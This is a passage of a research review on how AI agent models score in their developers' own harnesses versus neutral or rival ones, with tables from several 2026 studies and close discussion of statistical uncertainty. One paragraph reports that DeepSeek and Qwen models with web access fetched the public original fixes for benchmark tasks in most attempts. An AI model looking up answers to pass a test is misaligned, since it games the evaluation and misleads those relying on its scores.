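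### When the tools change after training

A smaller but better controlled experiment isolates the effect of the tools. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained models in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. A typical task is to clean a knife and put it in a drawer. The agent calls tools to walk around, open containers and pick things up.

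The researchers built three harnesses that give the agent different amounts of help. The sparse one describes each tool in a single line. The middle one also lists, at every step, the tools that would work at that moment. The rich one adds fuller descriptions, including what the agent must do before it can use a tool, and a reminder of what the agent is carrying. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters separately in each harness, using two reinforcement learning algorithms. GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit, while GiGPO also assigns credit to individual steps.

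Then they changed the tools but not the chores. In the milder change, they renamed the 13 tools and their arguments, so that `Go` became `NavigateTo`. In the stronger one, they merged the renamed tools into five. The agent now had to call `ReceptacleControl` and state in an argument that it wanted to navigate. The prompt described the new tools in each case. These are the success rates of the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs for each setup:

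| Training | Harness | Original tools | Renamed tools | Merged tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sparse | 7.4 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| None | Middle | 16.1 | 30.3 | 26.6 |
| None | Rich | 29.0 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | Sparse | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| GRPO | Middle | 76.2 | 78.2 | 63.6 |
| GRPO | Rich | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 |
| GiGPO | Sparse | 81.0 | 74.9 | 33.2 |
| GiGPO | Middle | 83.0 | 83.0 | 37.8 |
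| GiGPO | Rich | 86.9 | 82.5 | 69.6 |

Changing only the names did little harm to this model. But the 3-billion-parameter model, after GRPO training in the sparse harness, fell from 56.0% to 19.7% when the names changed.

Merging the tools lowered scores far more. After GRPO training in the sparse harness, the larger model solved 2.7% of the tasks with the merged tools, compared with 13.5% before any training. Training in one format had made the model worse at another, which the developers' statements about GPT and Claude could not establish. The larger model's smallest loss, about 13 points, came after GRPO training in the middle harness. After GiGPO training in the rich harness, it lost 17 points but still reached its highest score with the merged tools, 69.6%. The smaller model trained that way lost 11 points, from 82.1% to 71.0%.

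After GiGPO training in the sparse harness, 81.2% of the larger model's calls to the merged tools were malformed. The model invented tools that had never existed, such as `GoToLocation` and `GoToDiningTable`, rather than simply falling back on `Go`. The model trained in the rich harness wrote 95.7% of its calls correctly, but about a third of those were for actions that were impossible at that moment, for example because the agent was in the wrong place.

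Kim and colleagues tested each model in a harness as helpful as the one it had trained in, so the model trained in the rich harness still had full descriptions of the new tools during the test. Some of its resilience may come from that help. A list of currently usable tools was not enough, since the middle harness also supplied such a list and 75.1% of the GiGPO-trained model's calls there were malformed. With GRPO, though, the model trained in the middle harness handled the change better than the one trained in the rich harness, so extra information did not always make a model more resilient.

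They also tried training a model in the sparse harness and testing it in the rich one. Before training, moving from the sparse to the rich harness had raised the larger model's score from 7.4% to 29.0%. After GRPO training in the sparse harness, the same move made almost no difference (55.6% and 55.4%), while a model trained and tested in the rich harness reached 77.9%. With GiGPO training the gap was much smaller. The model trained in the sparse harness scored 82.2% in the rich one, against 86.9% for the model trained there. Evaluators may therefore be unable to make up for a mismatch by offering a better harness, because a model may not be able to use help that was missing during its training.

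Further training in the new harness can reduce some of the effect of the mismatch. Kim and colleagues took the smaller model trained with GiGPO in the sparse harness and trained it for another 100 steps in the rich one, a fifth of the original amount. Its score in the rich harness rose from 67.6% to 75.9%, still below the 82.1% it reached when trained there from the start.

The same pattern appeared on WebShop, a simulated online store, when Kim and colleagues split a general clicking tool into five specialised ones. With GiGPO, the model trained in a sparse harness fell from 54.7% to 33.5%, while the one trained in a richer harness fell only from 65.3% to 61.9%. In both experiments they used small models trained for one narrow kind of work, and they limit their conclusions to such models.

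### Training in many harnesses

If training with one set of tools makes a model brittle, training with many might prevent that. DeepSeek (2026) used a variety of tools to train DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model with 552 billion parameters, excluding a separate memory module. For office tasks, it built mock business software that reproduces the real tools' input formats and restrictions. For programming, it ran reinforcement learning in several versions of Claude Code, and in a mixture that included the coding harnesses OpenCode and Pi and two modes of its own DeepSeek Harness. It also merged models trained in different harnesses and started the next round of training from the merged model.

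DeepSeek then tested the finished model in eight setups, with the same tasks and the same settings for the model. Both benchmarks consist of programming and command-line tasks:

| Harness | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 74.2 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5 | 85.8 |
| Claude Code | 69.8 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | 67.6 | 85.8 |
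| Pi | 66.2 | 86.1 |
| Codex | 65.6 | 84.1 |
| OpenCode | 65.5 | 85.0 |

The scores span 8.7 points on DeepSWE and 6.5 on Terminal-Bench, with little sign that the model does better in its developer's harness. DeepSeek's own harness came first on one benchmark and mini-SWE-agent on the other, and two of the DeepSeek Harness's three modes scored below Claude Code on Terminal-Bench. Exposure to a harness in training doesn't predict its rank either. On both benchmarks, OpenCode, which DeepSeek names among its training harnesses, scored within a point of Codex, which it does not name.

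DeepSeek considers the result consistent with the variety of its training data. This is reasonable, but DeepSeek published no version of the model trained in a single harness, so nobody can tell how large the spread would have been without that variety. DeepSeek also ran these tests itself. Liu and Han's independent runs of the model gave similarly close scores on 445 SWE-bench tasks. On their 45 hard tasks, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, whereas it trailed by 8.7 points in DeepSeek's tests on DeepSWE, so the best harness for this model seems to depend on the benchmark.

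Even a modest spread can change a ranking. In DeepSeek's headline table, its model leads Claude Opus 5 on DeepSWE by 74.2% to 74.0%. DeepSeek's score comes from mini-SWE-agent, the agent specified in the benchmark's official setup. Its model would have been behind in the other seven setups.

Training a model on a variety of harnesses may not be enough to make it work well in all of them. Nex-N1's developers trained it on runs in many formats, and it did as well in Claude Code as in OpenHands. But it scored only 26.2% in OpenCode and 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent, gains of less than 8 points over its base model. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that mixing harnesses in the training data is not sufficient. One model is weak evidence for a general rule, especially since they had to extend its context window. Still, it makes it doubtful that variety alone explains DeepSeek's result. DeepSeek's model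 is also more than 15 times larger than Nex-N1, and DeepSeek trained it in live harnesses on an enormous scale.

### Whether agent training replaces the harness

A related idea is that training is making elaborate harnesses unnecessary. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) studied agents that build machine-learning systems on their own for up to 24 hours. Harnesses for this work typically tell the model which earlier attempt to improve, or divide the job among several agents. The paper compared four such harnesses with a simple alternative, one long session in which the model can read and write files, run code and decide for itself what to try next.

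Each comparison kept the time, hardware and model the same. With the strongest models, none of the elaborate harnesses beat the simple session. Additions to the simple session did not significantly help either, and one of them, running three parallel sessions that could send each other messages, seems to have done harm. With GLM 5.2, this setup won a medal by the standards of human competitions in 33.3% of runs, compared with 55.7% for the simple session. The smaller Gemma 4 31B, however, did better on average in an elaborate harness called MLEvolve, though the confidence intervals for the medal rates overlapped.

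Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that post-training on agent work now supplies what engineers used to build into the harness. They did not train any models, so this is a hypothesis. The stronger models also differ from Gemma in size and many other ways, and any of these differences could explain why they need less help from the harness.

If the hypothesis is right, it is good news for evaluators who use simple harnesses, but how well a model fits the harness may still affect its score. The simple session ran on OpenCode, with OpenCode's tools and a few extra ones. A model that can organise a day's work without guidance could still lose points because it was trained with a different editing tool. Post-training could make a model less reliant on an elaborate harness but more reliant on familiar tools.

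### What carries over to GPT and Claude

The open models show that training in one harness can make a model perform better there than in other harnesses, and in extreme cases can make it worse in other harnesses than it was before the training. There is no reason to think frontier models are immune, but a smaller share of their ability is likely to depend on any one harness. The base models in the programming study solved only 25% to 29% of the tasks in OpenHands, so fine-tuning, in some cases in that harness alone, supplied nearly half of the final score. The household agents learned almost everything they could do from one set of tools. GPT and Claude, by contrast, acquire their skills from far more training, and OpenAI described codex-1 as having been trained in a variety of environments.

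DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is probably the closest comparison to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because it is large and had extensive agent training. Its scores suggest differences of several points between harnesses, rather than the Nebius model's 29-point drop. But DeepSeek trained it in other companies' harnesses, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they do the same or in what proportion. If most of their agent training takes place in Codex and Claude Code, their models could depend more on those harnesses than DeepSeek's does on any of its own. DeepSeek now plans to develop its models and harness together, so its next model's scores may vary more between harnesses.

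The experiments also suggest that evaluators should check the logs for unreadable calls, invented tool names and requests that exceed a context limit, which they can often fix. But the absence of these errors doesn't prove that the harness suits the model. The household agent trained in the rich harness wrote nearly all its calls to the new tools correctly, yet its success rate was 17 percentage points lower than with the tools it knew.

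## The same model in its native harness and in a neutral one

Only Anthropic and OpenAI can retrain Claude and GPT in a different harness, but anyone can run the finished models in two harnesses on the same tasks. This is the most practical test for an evaluator because it measures how many points a model loses in a neutral harness. It doesn't measure how much of that loss comes from how well the model fits its native harness.

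Two unusually careful studies from 2026 compared the same models in native and neutral harnesses. Neither found that models reliably solve more tasks on average in their native harness, but one study could have missed a much larger advantage than the other.

### Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on private tasks

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used 256 tasks that the models are unlikely to have seen in training. Of these, 179 came from four private codebases at Arjmandi's employer. The other 77 were programming-contest problems that appeared at least 30 days after the latest training cutoff of any model in the study.

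Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's agent SDK and GPT-5.5 in the Codex SDK, which are the developers' harnesses in the form of software libraries. Both models also ran in deepagents, an open-source harness from the software company LangChain. Each model attempted 80 of the tasks twice in each of its two harnesses, with the same prompts and a fresh virtual machine for every run. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

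| Model | Native harness | deepagents | Native minus deepagents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8 | 50.0 | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 54.4 | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |

Opus did slightly better in the neutral harness and GPT-5.5 slightly better in its native one, but either gap could easily be due to chance. Arjmandi called this result a "robust null" in an August draft, but wrote more cautiously in the September revision that the intervals do not show the harnesses to be equivalent.

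Deepagents may not be fully neutral. LangChain names Claude Code as the main inspiration for deepagents, so it may be fairly similar to Claude models' native harness. LangChain has also started to tune deepagents to particular models. *Tuning Deep Agents to Work Well with Different Models*, by two LangChain employees (Trivedy and Daugherty, 2026), describes a profile for OpenAI's Codex models that replaces the usual editing tool with apply_patch and renames the command tool. It reports that this profile raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 33% to 53% on a hard subset of tau2-bench, a test of tool use over several turns of conversation, and that a profile with new prompts raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 43% to 53%.

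If those gains are typical, an untuned deepagents should have trailed the native harnesses by more than Arjmandi found. LangChain's reference pages don't list a profile by name for Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so both may well have run with the general settings. But the tau2-bench figures are LangChain's results for its own product, and its announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or runs. If LangChain picked tasks that models had failed in the old setup, the models would have passed some of them on a second try anyway.

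Arjmandi's choice of 80 tasks also affects the result. Each model first attempted all 256 tasks once in its native harness. Both models solved 132 and both failed 100. Only one model solved each of the other 24. Arjmandi kept those 24 and added 28 that both had solved and 28 that both had failed. Running fewer tasks saves money, and a task that every agent solves or every agent fails can't be used to distinguish two harnesses. But the 24 tasks with split results make up 30% of the pool and only 9% of the full set, so the scores don't represent performance on the full set.

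The selection of tasks may also have biased the comparison against Anthropic's harness. Opus had solved 54% of all the tasks in the first round but, judging from the counts, only 44% of the 80 that Arjmandi kept. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.5 were 58% and 56%. Running the tasks again corrects for bad luck in the first round, but not for the pool probably containing too many tasks that Opus failed because of its native harness.

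The time limit matters even more, because how an evaluator treats slow runs can change the result by more than the gap under study. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes and graded whatever patch existed at that point. In deepagents, Opus hit the limit in 32 of 160 runs, and 11 of those patches passed. GPT-5.5 hit it in 7 runs, and 4 of those patches passed. In their native harnesses, Opus hit the limit once and GPT-5.5 never did. The plan in a June design document was to count every timeout as a failure. Under that rule, the native harness would have led by 5 to 6 points with Opus and by about 3 with GPT-5.5. With a longer limit, deepagents might have overtaken the native harness with both models.

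The September revision also corrected an error in the costs. Arjmandi's software had counted twice some of the text that deepagents reloaded from a cache. On the corrected figures, deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as the native harness with Opus and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5, down from 2.6 and 1.8 in the draft. It is still uncertain which harness cost more with Opus, because 58 runs on the Anthropic account left no record of their usage. The double counting did not affect the grading.

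### Opposite results on two kinds of programming task

The small average gap for Opus 4.8 combines two large gaps in opposite directions:

| Model | Tasks | Native harness | deepagents | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 repository tasks | 37.7 | 46.7 | −9.0 | −17.2 to −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 contest tasks | 84.2 | 60.5 | +23.7 | +2.6 to +44.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61 repository tasks | 41.8 | 40.2 | +1.6 | −5.7 to +9.0 |
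| GPT-5.5 | 19 contest tasks | 100 | 100 | 0 | none |

The overall figure of −1.25 is the average of −9.0 and +23.7, weighted by the number of tasks of each kind, so it depends on the mix of tasks. With equal numbers of repository and contest tasks, the native harness would have led by about 7 points. GPT-5.5 solved all 19 contest problems in both harnesses, so those tasks can't show whether either harness is better for it.

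Arjmandi tested whether chance could explain the contrast by shuffling the labels "repository" and "contest" among the tasks. About 0.3% of shuffles produced a contrast as large as the real one. The original plan did predict that a native advantage might depend on the type of task, but Arjmandi chose this particular split after looking at the scores for each group of tasks, and no record remains of how many other splits were considered. The 0.3% figure would be strong evidence for a split chosen in advance, but it is weaker here because anyone who tries enough splits of the same data will find one with a striking contrast.

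The result's statistical significance depends on how many tests the correction counts. The corrected p-value is 0.013 for four tests and 0.10 for seven, the number Arjmandi used before a reviewer asked for a change. Most researchers would call the first significant but not the second. Neither count includes splits that Arjmandi may have considered and dropped.

The contest result is also based on very few runs. A lead of 23.7 points on 19 tasks is nine more successes in 38 attempts. And if familiarity with the native tools were the cause, it would probably help most in repository work, where the agent has to search and edit an existing codebase, rather than on short, self-contained puzzles. Testing the pattern will take a new study that fixes the two groups in advance and includes many more contest tasks. Until then, it is mainly a warning that an average near zero can hide effects that matter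 to particular users.

### Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode

Liu and Han obtained much more precise results, using seven models and the public tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They compared three harnesses: Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model with its native harness, Claude Code, among them. It had the same reasoning effort in all three and ran through Anthropic's own API, so no translation layer could distort the comparison.

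| Tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 391 tasks from the larger set | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| 45 hardest tasks | 36, 37 and 36 solved in three runs | 37 solved | 38 solved |

The larger set has 447 tasks, but only 391 have a completed run in every harness. Liu and Han randomized the task order beforehand, so the missing tasks should not bias the comparison.

On the 391 tasks, Claude Code has a small lead over mini-SWE-agent that may be due to chance. It solved 11 tasks that mini-SWE-agent failed, and failed 3 that mini-SWE-agent solved. If the two harnesses were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time, or 17% after correcting for the three comparisons between harnesses. The 90% interval for the lead is 0.4 to 3.9 percentage points. Claude Code's lead over OpenCode is 1.8 points, with an interval of 0.2 to 3.5. An advantage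 of 2 points is quite plausible on these tasks, and one of more than 4 is unlikely.

These tasks are too easy for Opus 5.5 to show much more than that. All three harnesses solved 358 of the 391 tasks and none solved another 15, so their results differed on only 18. The gap looks larger when measured by failures, because Claude Code failed 19 tasks, 30% fewer than the 27 that mini-SWE-agent failed. On a benchmark that Opus 5.5 fails half the time, a similar reduction in failures would raise the score by far more than 2 points.

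The 45 hardest tasks leave more room for a difference between the harnesses to show. Averaged over the runs, Claude Code scored 1.5 points lower than mini-SWE-agent on these tasks. The 95% interval for the difference is −10.4 to +7.4 points, so 45 tasks are too few to rule out a lead for Claude Code.

Opus 5.5 may also have seen some of the answers in training, because the original repairs are public on GitHub. A model that remembers a repair can reproduce it in almost any harness, which would make the harnesses look more alike than they are. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the original repair in 312 of 439 attempts, and 96% of the scored attempts that did so passed. Claude models fetched it in 4 of 445. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access, but a model could still use repairs it had memorised. Arjmandi's private tasks largely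 avoid this problem, and they were hard enough that Opus 4.8 solved only about half, but there were too few of them to give a precise answer.

Another of Liu and Han's experiments bears more directly on training. They changed Claude Code's tools while running the earlier Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hardest tasks. With the standard tools, it solved 36, 35 and 35 tasks in three runs. Without the file-editing tools, it had to make every edit through shell commands, and it solved 36 and 37 in two runs. It solved 34 without the shell, and 34 in a year-old version of Claude Code. With so few tasks, the experiment could miss a loss of several points, and Anthropic trained Claude on a shell tool as well as an editor. Still, a model that depended heavily on one editing tool should have done noticeably worse without it.

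### Swapping the harness and repeating the run

On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as a rerun did. Liu and Han also tested whether each harness had strengths of its own, in which case the tasks that it alone solved should tend to be the same from one run to the next. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases where only one of a pair of harnesses solved a task in each of two runs. It was the same harness both times in 5 cases and a different one in 7, which is about what chance would produce. They also found that a model edited mostly the same files whichever harness it was in. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of files, the average similarity was 0.80 between reruns, 0.79 between harnesses and 0.74 between models.

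However, the share of changed outcomes is a poor measure of advantage because it ignores direction. After a rerun, about as many tasks change from fail to pass as from pass to fail, so the score hardly moves. A new harness could change the same number of tasks, but nearly all in the same direction. Something similar happened in the first round of tests on the larger set. Harness swaps changed 9% to 16% of outcomes, compared with 13% for a rerun, but one of those swaps, from mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode, lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score by 9 points.

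That loss is one of the two clear exceptions to the general finding, and both involve OpenCode. With the same model, OpenCode also trailed Claude Code by 8 points. A response limit probably made OpenCode fail some of these tasks. Claude Code hit the same limit in 52 attempts, but it nearly always prompted the model to continue. But when Liu and Han gave OpenCode the same prompt, its success rate on 41 affected tasks rose only from 58.5% to 63.4%, which could be due to chance.

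The other exception is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks. The gap appeared in both runs, but it is the largest gap in 21 comparisons and comes from a small set of tasks, so chance has probably exaggerated it. OpenCode is not the native harness for any of these models, so neither exception is an advantage from using a native harness. But they show that using one neutral harness for every model can put a particular model at a disadvantage of 8 points or more.

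Liu and Han made one other native comparison, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash in DeepSeek's own command-line harness. It solved 21 of the 45 hardest tasks there, compared with 21 and 23 in two Claude Code runs, 22 in mini-SWE-agent and 19 in OpenCode. VentureBeat's report on an earlier version of the study, *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026), quotes this conclusion from it: "A vendor's own harness on its own model buys no score advantage." A single run on 45 tasks cannot support that. Liu and Han calculate that a test of that size would miss a true gap of 13 points about half the time. In the seven-model version of their paper, they claim only that DeepSeek's harness scored within the range of the other three.

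### Finding no difference and ruling one out

Failing to find a difference does not rule one out. To claim that a difference is no larger than 5 points, a researcher needs an interval that lies entirely between −5 and +5. Here are the native comparisons for Claude and GPT side by side:

| Model | Harnesses | Difference | Interval | Bounded within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's SDK minus deepagents | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 (95%) | No |
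| GPT-5.5 | Codex SDK minus deepagents | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 (95%) | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | +2.0 | +0.4 to +3.9 (90%) | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code minus OpenCode | +1.8 | +0.2 to +3.5 (90%) | Yes |

Arjmandi's measured differences are smaller than those for Opus 5.5, but they support a weaker conclusion because his data are consistent with a native harness being 7 points better for either of his models. His conclusion would still be weaker at the 90% confidence level, which researchers commonly use for claims about bounds because it leaves a 5% chance of error at each end. His intervals would then run from roughly −9 to +6 for Opus 4.8 and −3 to +6 for GPT-5.5, so both would still extend past the 5-point limit.

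Arjmandi knew the study was small. The original plan was to run each task three times, enough to detect an average gap of 8 to 10 points. To save money, Arjmandi cut this to two runs and fewer tasks. That raised the detectable gap to about 12 points, so a home advantage of 5 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

After running the larger set, Liu and Han tightened their limit from 10 points to 5, about the smallest gap that this set can reliably detect. The change made the test stricter, which eases the usual concern about choosing a threshold after seeing the data. They also published the intervals, so readers can apply their own limit. Eight of the 12 comparisons on the larger set met the 5-point limit. The other four compared OpenCode with each of the other two harnesses on the two Qwen models.

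These studies provide no comparable bound for a GPT model in Codex, because only Arjmandi tested one. The tight bound for Opus 5.5 limits the total difference between the harnesses, not the part due to how well the model fits each harness. Neither study ran a Claude model in Codex or a GPT model in Claude Code, so their results can't show whether a home advantage is making up for a native harness that is otherwise slightly worse.

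### Longer tasks and other kinds of work

All these tasks are short compared with what agents now do. Arjmandi allowed 20 minutes, and Liu and Han gave Opus 5.5 about 46 minutes. On the 45 hardest tasks, which mostly take a person one to four hours, Claude Opus 5 typically needed 30 to 40 steps in Claude Code. Tasks this short rarely fill the context window, so they barely test compaction.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, changed a harness to shorten old tool results as the context filled up. This produced large gains when the context window was tight. When the window was ample, scores on SWE-bench Verified and the related SWE-bench Pro were close with and without the change.

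Tight token budgets can reveal differences between harnesses even on short tasks. In Liu and Han's first runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses scored about 83%. When Liu and Han counted every attempt that had produced more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure, the scores fell to 53.5% in Claude Code, 49.2% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. This was only a recalculation, and a harness built to work within a budget might use fewer tokens. But an evaluator who sets a low token limit may end up measuring how efficiently a harness uses tokens.

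Outside programming, native harnesses have done somewhat better. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested agents on 656 cases from areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. In a typical case, the agent has to refund a duplicate charge and notify the customer. It succeeds only if it first establishes that the charge really is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund, and then takes exactly the right actions. Each of five models ran three times in a harness from its own developer and three times in a plain ReAct loop built with Inspect, an open-source framework for evaluations. The table gives the average percentage of cases solved:

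| Model | Native harness | ReAct in Inspect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.2 | 63.4 | +3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.4 | 61.0 | +4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.0 | 57.5 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 66.0 | 63.9 | +2.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.7 | 41.0 | −3.3 |

Four of the five models did better in their native harness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained the most, 5.5 points. It showed no advantage in Liu and Han's single run on 45 programming tasks, but that test was far too small to detect a gain of this size.

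Almost a third of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's overall gain comes from 86 cases that don't involve tool use. In these cases, the agent only has to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 96.5% of them right in its native harness and 83.7% in the ReAct loop. GLM-5.2 gained 20 points on the same cases, although it did worse in its native harness overall. A gap on such a simple judgement may come from how the harness words the question or reads the answer.

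Lin and colleagues did not run any model in another developer's harness, so the rest of the gains could come from the model's fit with its own harness or from the general benefit of a fuller one. The ranking also depends on the harness. Claude Opus 5 comes first when every model uses its native harness, and Qwen3.8-Flash comes first when they all use the ReAct loop, though the margins at the top are only about a point.

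## Models tested in rival developers' harnesses

Few researchers have run both Claude and GPT in both developers' harnesses, which is the direct test of whether each model works best in its own developer's harness. A model needs a translation layer to run in a rival's harness, and most researchers who compare harnesses choose neutral ones instead. The fullest set of results comes from a benchmark designed mainly to test office work in several languages.

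### Claude and GPT in each other's harnesses

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PolyWorkBench*, ran eight models in four harnesses on 67 workplace tasks. An agent might get instructions in Korean, log files in Chinese and operating procedures in English, and have to turn them into a finished document. A script checks the agent's files against a list of requirements and gives partial credit. One of the harnesses, Hermes, is a minimal one that gives the model only a shell. Each pairing had three runs, and the table shows the average score over all tasks in the best of the three, out of 100:

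| Model | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.3 | 69.8 | 77.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 70.9 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.5 | 80.8 | 79.4 | 83.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 85.5 | 88.7 | 85.3 | 82.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.5 | 78.1 | 78.3 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.6 | 79.7 | 70.8 | 75.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 79.3 | 68.2 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 80.1 | 76.6 | 78.2 | 74.2 |

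The gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses ranges from 0.9 points for GLM-5.1 to 22.5 for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 did far better in Claude Code than in any other harness, while Opus 4.7 did equally well in Claude Code and Hermes. GPT-5.5 also did best in Hermes, and Codex ranked third of the four harnesses for that model.

Li and colleagues report scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in both Codex and Claude Code, so the interaction between model and harness can be calculated. Moving from Codex to Claude Code raised Opus 4.8's score by 22.5 points and GPT-5.5's by 0.7. The interaction is the difference between these gains, 21.8 points, or 17.8 if Opus 4.7 replaces Opus 4.8. Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but Liu and Han's estimates for 45 coding tasks would imply a standard error of very roughly 8 points for an interaction on 67 tasks, so a result this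 large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

GPT-5.5 did no better in Codex than in Claude Code, though, as one would expect it to if each model were fitted to its own harness. Claude Code isn't simply a much better product either. It beat Codex by only 2.3 points on average for the five models from other developers, and GLM-5.2's score in Codex was the second highest in the table. The poor scores of both Claude models in Codex still need explaining.

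The GPT half of the calculation is also unreliable. The paper reports a second measure, which takes the best of three results on each task. GPT-5.5 scores 90.5 on it in Codex and 81.5 in Claude Code, which looks like a home advantage. But 81.5 is also its score for the best single run in Claude Code, so the other two runs apparently didn't improve the result on any task. In the other three harnesses, the extra runs added 7 to 12 points. Perhaps the two Claude Code runs failed, or the table contains an error. The paper's breakdown by language omits GPT-5.5's results in both Claude Code and Codex.

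The finding that Claude models do worse in a rival's harness has some independent support. In *SCLATE* (2026), a platform for testing agents that continue to learn, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 61.7% of 585 tasks in Claude Code and 52.1% in Codex. The gap was almost the same on the 168 normal tasks (9.5 points) as on the 417 harder ones (9.6). Sonnet 5's overall loss was less than half of Opus 4.8's, but it was measured on a much larger set of tasks. Because the comparison covers only one model, it can't establish whether the harness's effect depends on the model.

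### Research tasks lasting hours

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on much longer tasks. In each of the 36 tasks, the agent starts with a working program or model that has obvious room for improvement and has 2 to 12 hours to improve it by running experiments. The score, again given here out of 100, compares the result with the starting version and an expert's solution. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code each made three attempts per task in Claude Code, in their native harness and in OpenCode. Claude Code is Opus's native harness.

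Each model's best score from three attempts hardly depended on the harness, varying by at most 3.5 points. Average scores varied more. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.9 points higher in Codex than in Claude Code, and Kimi averaged 5.5 points higher in its own Kimi Code CLI. The harness therefore seems to have affected how often attempts went badly more than how well a model could do on a good attempt.

But GPT-5.5 and Kimi did almost as well in OpenCode, a neutral harness, as in their native harnesses, trailing by 0.5 and 0.9 points. Switching from Claude Code to OpenCode gave them most of the gain that switching to their native harnesses did. Running them in a rival's harness did lower scores, at least for Kimi, but there is little sign that they benefit specifically from their own developers' harnesses.

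The three models ranked in the same order in every setup, but the gaps between them changed slightly. Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 7.6 points on the average attempt when every model ran in Claude Code, and by 5.7 when each ran in its native harness. A shared harness made by one model's developer can therefore favor that developer's model without changing the ranking. The researchers did not run Opus in Codex, the pairing that performed so poorly in *PolyWorkBench*.

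### Native harnesses against several alternatives

More studies compare native harnesses with a range of others. The largest is by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*. They ran five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks, and added Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. TUA-Bench covers general work in a terminal, ALE-CLI covers professional workflows, and their version of Terminal-Bench 4 has 63 hard command-line tasks. openJiuwen is a toolkit from which the researchers assembled a coding agent themselves. Scores are out of 100:

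| Benchmark | Model | Native | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 68.9 | 65.2 | 58.8 | 58.2 | 65.4 |
| TUA-Bench | GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| ALE-CLI | Claude Opus 5 | 54.3 | 53.1 | 43.5 | 50.2 | 51.3 |
| ALE-CLI | GPT-6 Astra | 56.3 | 53.9 | 49.0 | 58.5 | 56.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Claude Opus 5 | 49.2 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 |
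| Terminal-Bench 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 55.6 | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 |

The researchers compare each native harness with the best alternative and conclude that a developer's own harness isn't reliably the best. Claude Code came first on two benchmarks and Codex on none. The comparison is a hard test because the native harness has to beat four rivals at once, which would happen only one time in five if all five harnesses were equally good.

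An evaluator who picks one alternative in advance can expect a score closer to the average of the four. Claude Code beat that average by 7.0, 4.8 and 8.3 points on the three benchmarks. Codex trailed it by 0.6 points on TUA-Bench and beat it by 1.8 and 1.6 on the others. So Claude again gains from its native harness, while GPT hardly does. Each task counted only once, so some of these differences are noise.

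The study also includes a third native pairing, DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek's own harness, though the researchers don't treat it as one. The model got the lowest of its four harness scores there on both TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI. It got its highest Terminal-Bench 4 score in that harness, but solved only 6 of 63 tasks. The most consistent match in the study was Kimi K3 with openJiuwen, which is not Kimi's native harness. Kimi K3 scored 5.6 to 11.1 points higher in openJiuwen than in its next-best harness on all three benchmarks.

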